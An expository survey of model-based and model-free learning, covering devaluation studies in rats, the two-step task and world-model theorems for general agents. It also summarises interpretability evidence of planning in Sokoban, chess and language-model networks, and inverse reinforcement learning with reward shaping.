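Dickinson proposed in 1985 that training makes behaviour less sensitive to its outcome because a well-trained rat presses a lever at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. On this account, the amount of training does not itself matter. In support, he cited evidence that rats also form habits early if their rate of pressing makes little difference to their rate of reward.

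Daw and colleagues offer a different explanation. They assume that the brain has a model-based and a model-free system, that both estimate the same action values, and that the more certain estimate controls behaviour. Uncertainty here comes from what the animal doesn't know, such as whether a lever ever gives a reward, and not from chance. An animal can be certain that a lever gives a reward half the time.

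Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe the trade-off as one between simple computation and efficient use of experience. Early in training, an agent learns more from each observation by using a world model than by caching. Caching requires repeated experience of the whole sequence from action to reward, but its estimates eventually become reliable, whereas a search that prunes paths can remain inaccurate no matter how good the model is.

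An invented example shows how control could pass from one system to the other. Let the variance of the cached estimate be $40/n$ after $n$ training trials, and the variance of the searched estimate be $4/n + 1$, where the 1 comes from pruning errors. The searched estimate is more certain before trial 36, and the cached one is more certain after it. For an action right next to the reward, the search is short, so pruning might contribute only 0.2, and the switch would come at trial 180.

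This fits the findings that actions close to the reward stay sensitive to devaluation for longer, and that rats remain sensitive when they train with several actions and several outcomes, since each cached value then gets less training. But Dickinson's proposal also predicts the second finding, because a rat that keeps switching between a lever and a chain continues to experience periods without pressing, and so continues to learn what pressing does. Separating the two explanations would require varying how strongly reward depends on the rate of pressing while keeping both estimates equally certain, which is hard to arrange.

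### The two-step task

The most influential test in people is the two-step task. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) presents it as space travel. The participant picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets, and picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts over time, so the participant has to keep learning. *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making* reproduces the probabilities of the original version, in which each spaceship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time.

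Trials are informative when a spaceship lands on the planet it visits less often. Suppose someone takes the left ship, lands on the planet the right ship usually visits, and gets treasure from an alien there. A model-free learner credits the left ship, because choosing it preceded the reward. A model-based learner credits the planet and takes the right ship next time, because that ship is more likely to go there.

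| Last trip | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, reward | Same ship | Same ship |
| Unusual planet, reward | Same ship | Other ship |
| Usual planet, no reward | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet, no reward | Other ship | Same ship |

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found both model-free and model-based influences on people's choices. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both kinds of prediction, in the proportions that best explained the choices. They had expected it to reflect only model-free prediction errors, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea of two separate systems. Later work has also found a mixture in people's choices. In a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict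 real-life impact of drinking intentions*, the average weight on model-based choice was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is purely model-free and 1 is purely model-based.

Such a weight is harder to interpret than it once seemed. Kuperwajs and colleagues report two kinds of objection. Some researchers argue that a sophisticated model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern. For example, a participant could treat the planet of the last reward as part of the current state and learn the policy "after a reward on the red planet, take the left ship; after one on the blue planet, take the right ship". That policy gives the model-based answer after every reward, without forward search. Others argue that apparently model-free choices can come from planning with a false model. A participant who thinks the choice of ship affects the aliens' generosity has a reason to repeat a rewarded choice, even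 after an unusual flight.

The original task also gave people little reason to plan. If the best alien on one planet gives a reward 60% of the time and the best alien on the other 40%, choosing the right ship raises the chance of a reward only from 46% to 54%. Someone who scores low on model-based choice may be able to plan but not think it worth the effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) therefore includes data from a newer version in which planning increases the chance of a reward by more.

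### Whether facts and goals need practical inference

Psychologists who describe a rat as combining a desire with a belief use the same notion of practical inference as Millikan. She thinks that pure descriptions and pure directives are useless to a creature incapable of practical inference. She adds that storing information with no immediate use, or representing a goal before knowing how to act on it, is more advanced than responding to a signal like the hen's food call.

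Rats can store such information. In an experiment Blodgett published in 1929, as Shea and colleagues recount it, some rats explored a maze that contained no food. When they later discovered food there, they went directly to it on their next run, while rats without the earlier exploration needed several trials. Information about the layout could not have directed the first group towards food while they were exploring, because there was none. It became useful when they had a goal to combine it with, as Millikan's view predicts.

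There is also some evidence of how animals combine a stored policy with reasoning from ends to means. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus normally fire when the rat is at particular places. When the rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the cells for places along the paths ahead fire in sequence. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that these sequences closely match where the rat goes next.

Millikan's claim is less secure for artificial learners. Given the fact "at A" and the goal "be at B", the goal-conditioned policy for the two sites returns "leave". But the agent may look up this pair in a four-entry table without believing that leaving A leads to B. If practical inference requires a belief about means, such an agent uses a fact and a goal without making a practical inference.

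Millikan could answer that the lookup is itself a very simple practical inference, because it combines a fact with a goal to select an action. But this reduces her claim to a much weaker one, that separate facts and goals are useless unless something combines them, which the table does. The more interesting claim, that the creature must work out what would achieve its goal, seems false of a creature that uses a small table. It may still be roughly true of animals in a varied world, where a table would need an entry for every combination of situation and goal, including ones the animal has never met.

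The critic in an actor-critic method raises a different difficulty. Its estimate that A is worth 10 describes what to expect. Training uses the estimate to adjust the actor's policy, so the estimate is useful even though the agent never reasons from it to an action. It has a use only because the learning rule favours higher returns, but a learning rule can favour something without *representing* it as a goal, and Millikan's claim is about representations.

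### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment are also capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

There can be a reason for an action without the agent acting for that reason. While the nuts are good, any animal at A has an excellent reason to leave, even if it has no information about nuts. A planner leaves *for* that reason in a fairly direct sense, because it computes its choice from the information that leaving leads to B and that nuts are worth 2, and different information would have produced a different choice. For an animal with only a stored policy, the same facts may explain how it acquired the entry "leave", but it doesn't use them to choose what to do at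 A today.

An animal with stored action values falls in between. It leaves because 18 is more than 17.2, so something like "leaving brings a higher return" is part of its reason for leaving. But it has no information on what makes the return higher. When the nuts lose their worth, it cannot connect this with the 18 until it has gone back to B.

A stricter view would deny that some of these animals are agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency. An animal that had only a stored policy would lack this ability. But an overtrained rat may press the lever out of habit and still be able to model the outcomes of other actions, so it would count as an agent even though this ability doesn't explain its pressing. Butlin's two grades have an advantage over the strict view, which ignores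 the difference between an image classifier and a system that has learned which actions bring reward.

### Whether a policy inherits the reasons behind it

Suppose one animal works out the policy "leave A, stay at B" by searching a world model, stores the policy and then forgets the model. A second animal learns the same policy by trial and error. The first animal reached its policy by reasoning from ends to means. When it leaves A a month later, does it still act for the reasons that led it to that policy?

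An agent might act for reasons it worked out earlier, without reasoning again at the time. Someone who decides on Monday, after careful thought, to travel on Friday does not usually repeat the reasoning at the station, but we would still explain the trip by the reasons they had on Monday. Butlin argues in earlier work that past learning can give an action a goal. If so, past planning could perhaps give it a reason.

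But the traveller usually remembers the purpose of the trip as well as the conclusion they reached, so they will probably cancel if they hear on Thursday that the meeting is off. The first animal cannot adjust in this way. When the nuts become worthless, it keeps leaving A, just as the second animal does, and no change at either site will make the two behave differently unless one of them learns something new. The first animal's reasons explain why it adopted the policy, but saying that it still acts for those reasons adds nothing to the explanation of its present behaviour and makes it sound responsive to considerations that no longer affect it.

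The case for inherited reasons is much stronger if the animal keeps its model and would search again on learning that the nuts are bad. It need not search at every step. A stored policy, like the traveller's intention, can save the effort of planning while remaining open to revision. The case depends on whether the animal would revise the policy in light of news about the nuts before acting on it.

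In people and other animals, a change in an outcome's value may alter the policy without any deliberation at the moment of choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues report evidence that people simulate outcomes when they are choosing, when they receive a reward, and while they rest between trials. They also describe proposals on which the model-free system learns from the model-based system's computations. Such an animal could learn that nuts make it ill, rest for an hour while its brain replays walks between the two sites, and arrive at A with "stay" already stored. It would then pass a devaluation test by using the stored action, without planning during the test.

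Such an animal does not search forward when it acts, so it would not count as acting for reasons under a test that requires search at that moment. That test seems too strict, since the animal stays because the nuts are worthless. A devaluation experiment may also fail to distinguish such an animal from one that plans when it acts. Rats that stop pressing a lever a day after an illness may have planned at the lever, or they may have revised a stored policy overnight. Testing some rats before they have had time to rest would help to distinguish these possibilities, provided they had already tasted the food again and found they disliked it.

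## World models and planning inside trained policies

A devaluation experiment tests only whether an animal will still work for a food it no longer wants, but an observer can give a goal-conditioned policy thousands of goals. The policy's choices may reveal how its environment works, even if nobody built a world model into it. If the policy is a neural network, researchers can also record its internal activity and change it to see the effects.

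People use "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists learned simulators and video generators among its meanings, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define the term more narrowly as any approximation of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ with a known limit on its error. They prove that a policy that performs well enough on enough different goals determines such a model.

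### The assumptions of the theorem

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in. Its policy is deterministic and may depend on the whole history as well as the goal.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or perform a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Compound goals are sequences of these, or choices between such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine, getting the right result each time, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

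Two numbers describe the agent's competence, a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$ (delta). For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best possible policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned or what it is made of.

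### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose the path from A to B becomes unreliable, so that an attempt to leave A succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the animal at A. Leaving B still always works. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 can find it by starting the animal at B and offering it a choice of two goals:

- Leave B at once, then make ten attempts to leave A, of which at most $k$ succeed.
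- Stay at B for one step, then make ten attempts to leave A, of which more than $k$ succeed.

The animal cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so it is in effect betting, and its first move shows which way it bet.

| $k$ | Chance that at most $k$ succeed | Chance that more than $k$ succeed | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Stay |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Stay |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Leave |
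| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Leave |

An animal that always makes the better bet switches from staying to leaving when $k$ reaches 7, the median number of successes. Only a probability between about 0.64 and 0.74 would produce a switch at 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7, which happens to be exactly right.

A less competent animal may switch slightly too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.4, it can take the worse bet only when that bet's chance of winning is at least 60% of the better one's. At $k = 7$ the chances are 38% and 62%, which just meets this condition, so the animal might wait to switch until 8, which would give an estimate of 0.8. It cannot switch at 6, because the worse bet's chance there is below the 60% threshold.

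Richens and colleagues show that for a maximum depth $n$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Making $m$ attempts requires a goal of depth $2m+1$, so ten attempts require a depth of 21. With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.4$, the error is at most 0.19 for ten attempts, 0.06 for a hundred and 0.02 for a thousand. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, a better rate holds, with one part of the error shrinking as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ and the other as $1/n$.

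The bound approaches zero as the depth increases, for any $\delta$ below 1. So even an agent that often fails can determine an accurate model, as long as its failure rate stays below some fixed limit on very deep goals. Rare events are harder to recover. If leaving A failed only once in a hundred attempts, the best bets in the ten-attempt game would be the same as if it never failed, so an agent could play that game perfectly without any information about the failures.

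Each question in this game covers all 1,024 orders in which ten attempts can succeed or fail. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses questions with just two sequences. For example, the animal could bet on either three successes in a row or a single failure. The chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so it should bet on the successes. If the first option requires four successes, its chance falls to 0.24 and the animal should bet on the failure. These two answers alone place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

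### Testing the extraction procedure

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then questioned them using a simplified version of the algorithm. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

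| Greatest goal depth | Trained on 500 steps | Trained on 4,000 steps | Trained on 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any $\delta$ below 1. The procedure still worked well for agents whose *average* failure rate was low, which is more encouraging for practical use than the theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives some theory for this case, with a bound that depends on average rather than worst-case performance and allows randomised policies.

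However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates, and the algorithm saw only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that querying an agent can recover a model it is known to have, but doesn't test whether a network trained without a model acquires one. The table also suggests that the procedure was recovering the agents' own estimates, including their mistakes, because beyond a depth of about 100, further depth reduced the error little, while more training still reduced it substantially.

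Richens and colleagues also argue that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model, even if not in the real environment. An animal that wrongly believed the path worked nine times in ten would bet accordingly, and the observer would recover 0.9.

### Agents with one-step goals or a single goal

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal that must be achieved immediately after its first action, but has no competence at longer goals, its policy places no limit on any transition probability. If the animal at A chooses to leave when the goal is to be at B next, we learn only that leaving is at least as likely as staying to take it there. Both chances might be 0, or both might be 1. In general, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal,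 whatever those effects were.

An agent with only one goal can be just as uninformative, even if that goal is distant. In the two-site example, "leave A, stay at B" was the best policy when leaving A always worked. If leaving works with probability $q$, trying until it succeeds is worth $18q/(0.1 + 0.9q)$, compared with 10 for staying at A, so leaving is better whenever $q$ is above 1/9. An observer who saw this policy and knew the rewards, the discount and everything else about the two sites could conclude only that leaving works more than about 11% of the time.

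*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much such a policy reveals about the environment. An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities treats all possible environments as equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal. For a very broad class of rewards, this provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For two sites and two actions, with a reward that depends only on where the animal is, that is 2 bits. Each of the four policies is best in a quarter of the possible environments, so knowing the best policy rules out the other three quarters. The policy still doesn't determine the transition probabilities exactly, because they are real numbers and no finite number of bits can do that.

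The policies in the theorem are so informative because they cover a range of goals. A goal-conditioned policy contains a separate policy for each goal, and each one rules out some environments.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes shows that an agent can avoid learning its environment by acting at random, but only up to a point. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its first move in every betting game, it takes the better bet half the time, so it always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. With a failure rate below 1/2, however, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the two bets' chances of success differ enough, and an observer can again find where it switches.

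The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic policies. With a success probability of 0.7, a failure rate of 0.4 and a hundred attempts, the error bound is 0.11, compared with 0.06 in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to make the required attempts. It only needs to know which bet is better at the start, and it may achieve the goal without ever being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent had a time limit. It would also fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, since an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can meet such goals without any information about the transitions.

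Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, aim for a model of the observations rather than the hidden states. They assume that the environment repeatedly returns to its starting point, so an observer can recreate a history and test the agent again. Such a model seems closer to what people ordinarily mean when they say a blindfolded agent knows its surroundings.

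The recovered model is also limited because its transition probabilities predict the effects of an action but do not generally answer counterfactual questions, as *What Capable Agents Must Know* points out. For example, the model can give the chance that leaving A will succeed. But if the animal stays at A one morning, the model may not determine whether leaving would have worked that morning, which depends on whether the path was flooded.

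### Knowing some parts of the world

The theorem requires competence across all goals up to some depth, although the proof uses only a small set of them. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uniform competence is too much to expect. They prove that if a deterministic policy ignores history and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a sufficiently deep goal on which it does worse. The original bound therefore cannot guarantee unlimited accuracy at unlimited depth for any imperfect agent of this kind.

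Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time, by testing the agent on goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. In one experiment, their limit on the error at a depth of 100 was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the earlier theorem. However, the certifying procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can only check whether an agent is right about something the tester already knows.

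In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reached both almost optimally. In a similar task, they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, and the agent often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiments, the agent planned with a model estimated from data.

They also show why certification is needed. If a policy does poorly on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct an imaginary environment in which it does well on them, with at least one transition probability that differs from the true one by a definite amount. To conclude that an agent has information about the actual world, one therefore needs independent evidence that it succeeds there, not just some world in which its behaviour makes sense.

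### A model one can recover and a model the agent uses

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They add that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model but does not show how the agent uses it, for instance whether it plans. The difference between having a world model and using it to plan matters more than the paper's title suggests, as the betting game shows.

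The ten-attempt game has eleven questions, one for each $k$ from 0 to 10. An animal could answer them all correctly from a table with "stay" for 0 to 6 and "leave" for 7 to 10. An observer can infer from the table that the path succeeds about seven times in ten, but the animal need not represent that number, and it doesn't calculate anything from it. If the path got worse and succeeded only four times in ten, a planner could get every answer right by correcting one probability, while the animal with the table would have to relearn its answers for 4, 5 and 6 separately.

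A defender of the stronger reading can reply that real agents could not store such tables. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so any agent that handles most of them must compress its answers, and a world model combined with a planner is a very compact way to do that. This seems a good reason to expect planning in versatile agents, but memory plays no role in the theorem. The proof requires the agent to succeed on only a small set of goals, so it applies equally to an agent that has memorised the answers to those goals and can do nothing else.

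The theorem establishes that no training method can make an agent competent at these goals unless the training provides enough information to determine the transition probabilities. To find out whether the agent uses that information as a model, one has to look at how it produces its choices.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually study what a network represents by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe predicts well, the activity contains information about that fact. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activity and check whether the network behaves as though the fact had changed.

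Probing can reveal knowledge that questioning would miss, such as an accurate model in an agent that plans badly. But as Richens and colleagues note, researchers train probes on correct answers, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. A probe might also predict an agent's future moves without detecting a plan. In a game without chance, the current position and the policy determine every later move, so a powerful enough probe could predict those moves from the position alone. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence of a plan only if the probe is simple and does much better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw input.

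### Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one step to the next, to play the game without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network nonetheless solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, which would not help a policy that merely matched positions to moves.

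Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this kind of network. They used linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did better than probes that received only the board. The decoded plan became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

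To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity at a few squares to represent a plan to take the long route. The network usually took the long route after these changes, but much less often after similar random changes.

The rival explanation is that the network has learned many local shortcuts, such as "with a wall here and a target there, push left". The probes would then be decoding tendencies to push in certain directions, and strengthening a tendency would change the route. This could explain the results of some of the interventions. It explains less well why extra time helps and how the decoded plans develop. Bush and colleagues found that the network extended the plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropped parts that didn't work.

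In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same design. It sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions, which apparently gave it more time to compute. They could also control its later moves by changing its internal state. A 2025 follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels store future moves, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position. The network uses these connections, which form part of a transition model, to lengthen its plans.

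The shortcuts and the planner may not be entirely separate, since a rule that extends a path by one square is itself local. The whole process resembles planning because the network applies such rules repeatedly, to positions it has not reached, before it acts. But this evidence comes from one kind of network in one game, and the network's internal layout matches the squares of the board, which probably makes such plans easier for the network to learn and for researchers to find.

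### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the network alone. To avoid positions with an obvious best move, they chose puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the network's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

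They also replaced the activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. This especially damaged the network's choice of *first* move when the square was the destination of its later move. Some components of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones.

The evidence is weaker than for Sokoban in one respect, because the network learned to imitate the results of Leela's search, which itself looks ahead. The results show that a network can learn to look ahead in a single pass, but not that it would discover look-ahead by itself. Pattern recognition is also a stronger alternative explanation here. Chess players recognise standard combinations of moves, and a network that recognised one could represent its third move without comparing it with alternatives. The interventions show that the later move affects the earlier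 one, which rules out a purely reactive policy, but they do not show a search over many possible lines.

### Language models

Language models learn from text that describes many actions and their consequences. Zhu suggests that predicting such text may teach a model something about how the world changes, even though nobody designed the training to do so.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) provides one of the clearest demonstrations in a smaller model, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could still decode which pieces were on each square. When the researchers changed this internal board, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the intervention. However, Richens and colleagues exclude such representations of the current state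 from their definition of a world model, because a board position alone does not predict what follows an action.

Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found something closer to a plan in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also tested 25 poems by inserting a different word into the model's activity at this point, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

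The intervention changed the words in the middle of the line as well as the ending, and the new words led naturally to the new ending. An association between "grab it" and "rabbit" would not explain this, since it would only make "rabbit" more likely wherever it fits. The model was therefore selecting earlier words partly for where they would lead. This selection is a plan in a modest sense, with a target a few words ahead, and it involves no prediction of how anything outside the text will respond.

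A policy can also perform well with a poor world model. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on taxi routes through New York. The networks nearly always gave valid directions between two points. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from one network's answers contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. When about 1% of streets were closed, forcing occasional detours, that network's share of valid routes dropped from nearly all to about two thirds.

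As with the betting questions, the network correctly answered most of the route questions it was given in training, but it had no map that would let it answer nearby ones. A network trained on random routes, which included places and turns that no efficient driver would choose, handled the detours much better.

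## What a policy reveals about the agent's goals

Someone who watches the animal walk from A to B and stay there will probably conclude that it prefers the food at B. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) generalises this inference, saying that we can "translate back and forth from goal space into action space". Finding a good policy for a given reward translates goals into actions. Inferring goals from actions is much less certain, even for an observer who knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works.

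### The rewards that fit a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A given policy is usually optimal for many reward functions, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the full set.

Suppose an observer knows that the discount factor is 0.9 and that walking earns 0, but doesn't know what the foods are worth to the animal. Let a step of staying earn $x$ at A and $y$ at B. Under "leave A, stay at B", the value of B is $10y$ and the value of A is $9y$. The policy is optimal if no other action does better at either site:

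- At B, staying is worth $10y$ and leaving is worth $8.1y$, so staying is at least as good when $y \ge 0$.
- At A, leaving is worth $9y$ and staying one more step is worth $x + 8.1y$, so leaving is at least as good when $x \le 0.9y$.

The original rewards, (1, 2), meet both conditions. So do (1, 100), which makes nuts a hundred times as good as berries, and (−5, 0), which makes berries harmful and nuts worthless. With (−5, 0), walking back and forth forever would be just as good as the observed policy. The rewards (0, 0) also meet both conditions, because every policy is optimal when no food has any value.

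On a graph of $x$ against $y$, the rewards that fit the policy form a wedge with its tip at the origin, covering about 37% of all directions. Some policies, such as "Stay at A, stay at B", narrow the rewards down further. That policy is optimal only if each food is worth at least 0.9 times as much as the other, and the rewards that meet this condition cover less than 2% of directions.

Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition for a reward that depends only on the state. For every state and every action $a$ that the policy rejects there,

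$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead to a next state that is, on average, at least as valuable as the one the rejected action leads to. If a reward satisfies the condition, so does any positive multiple of it. A reward that is the same in every state, including zero, always satisfies it.

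### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. In the two-site example, the policy's action beats the alternative by $0.9y - x$ at A and by $1.9y$ at B. If both rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the sum of these margins is greatest at $x = -1$ and $y = 1$, so we would infer that the animal dislikes berries. With a strong enough penalty on large rewards, the answer changes to $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and we would infer that the animal is indifferent to berries.

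Komanduru and Honorio instead look for the smallest total reward that gives every choice a margin of at least 1. For the two sites, that rule gives about (−0.53, 0.53). All three answers fit the policy perfectly, but all three are wrong about berries, which the animal in the example likes half as much as nuts. The behaviour is the same in each case, so the answers differ because of the selection rules.

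Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's *Offline Inverse RL* describes a more cautious approach that estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the agent's behavior and leaves choosing one until later. The choice matters when someone wants to predict or assist the agent in new circumstances. Suppose the path deteriorates until an attempt to leave A succeeds only one time in twenty. An animal with rewards of (1, 2) should now stay with its berries, while one with rewards of (1, 100) should keep trying to leave.

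An observer could use such changes to narrow the set. If berries are worth something to the animal, and it gives up on leaving once the chance of success falls below $q$, then

$$\frac{y}{x} = 1 + \frac{1}{9q}$$

If an animal plans perfectly and knows the state of the path, giving up below 1/9 means that it values nuts twice as much as berries. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a related result for agents that also gain from varying their choices. Observing such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to an added constant.

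### Potential-based shaping

So far the observer has known that walking earns nothing. An observer who doesn't know this faces a further ambiguity, which Ng, Harada and Russell discovered while studying how to help agents learn, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Designers often give an agent extra rewards for making progress, a practice called reward shaping. But suppose they give the animal a bonus of 5 whenever it arrives at B. Walking back and forth forever is now worth about 26 from A, compared with 23 for going to B and staying there, so the animal keeps walking back and forth to collect the bonus.

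Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses it again on leaving. Over any endless run, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect this total, so this kind of shaping cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also show that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

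The table shows three shaped versions of the animal's rewards:

| Action | Original | Potentials 0 at A, 10 at B | Potentials 0 at A, 20 at B | Potentials 18 at A, 20 at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Leave A | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave B | 0 | −10 | −20 | −3.8 |

In the third column of rewards, eating nuts earns nothing and the animal gets all its reward from walking to B. In the last column, the potentials are the values of the best policy, so the right action always earns 0 and a mistake earns less. An animal with these rewards could choose correctly without looking beyond the next step.

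"Leave A, stay at B" is the best policy in every column, so an observer who knows only the policy can't tell whether the animal walks to B for the nuts or eats nuts because that keeps it at B.

### What other kinds of data leave open

An observer may have more than a list of the best actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined even if the observer had an unlimited amount of it:

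| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Runs of an optimal policy | The same, and much more about states the policy never visits |
| Action probabilities of a noisily rational agent | Potential-based shaping |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
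| Noiseless comparisons between stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and the rewards of impossible transitions |

If the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, we also cannot tell how that reward is divided among the possible next states, even with complete data about policies.

A noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage under the best policy and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With the original rewards and $\beta = 1$, the animal leaves A with probability 0.69 and stays at B with probability 0.98. An observer who knows $\beta$ can infer from these probabilities margins of 0.8 at A and 3.8 at B. If walking earns 0, then $0.9y - x = 0.8$ and $1.9y = 3.8$, so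 the rewards must be (1, 2).

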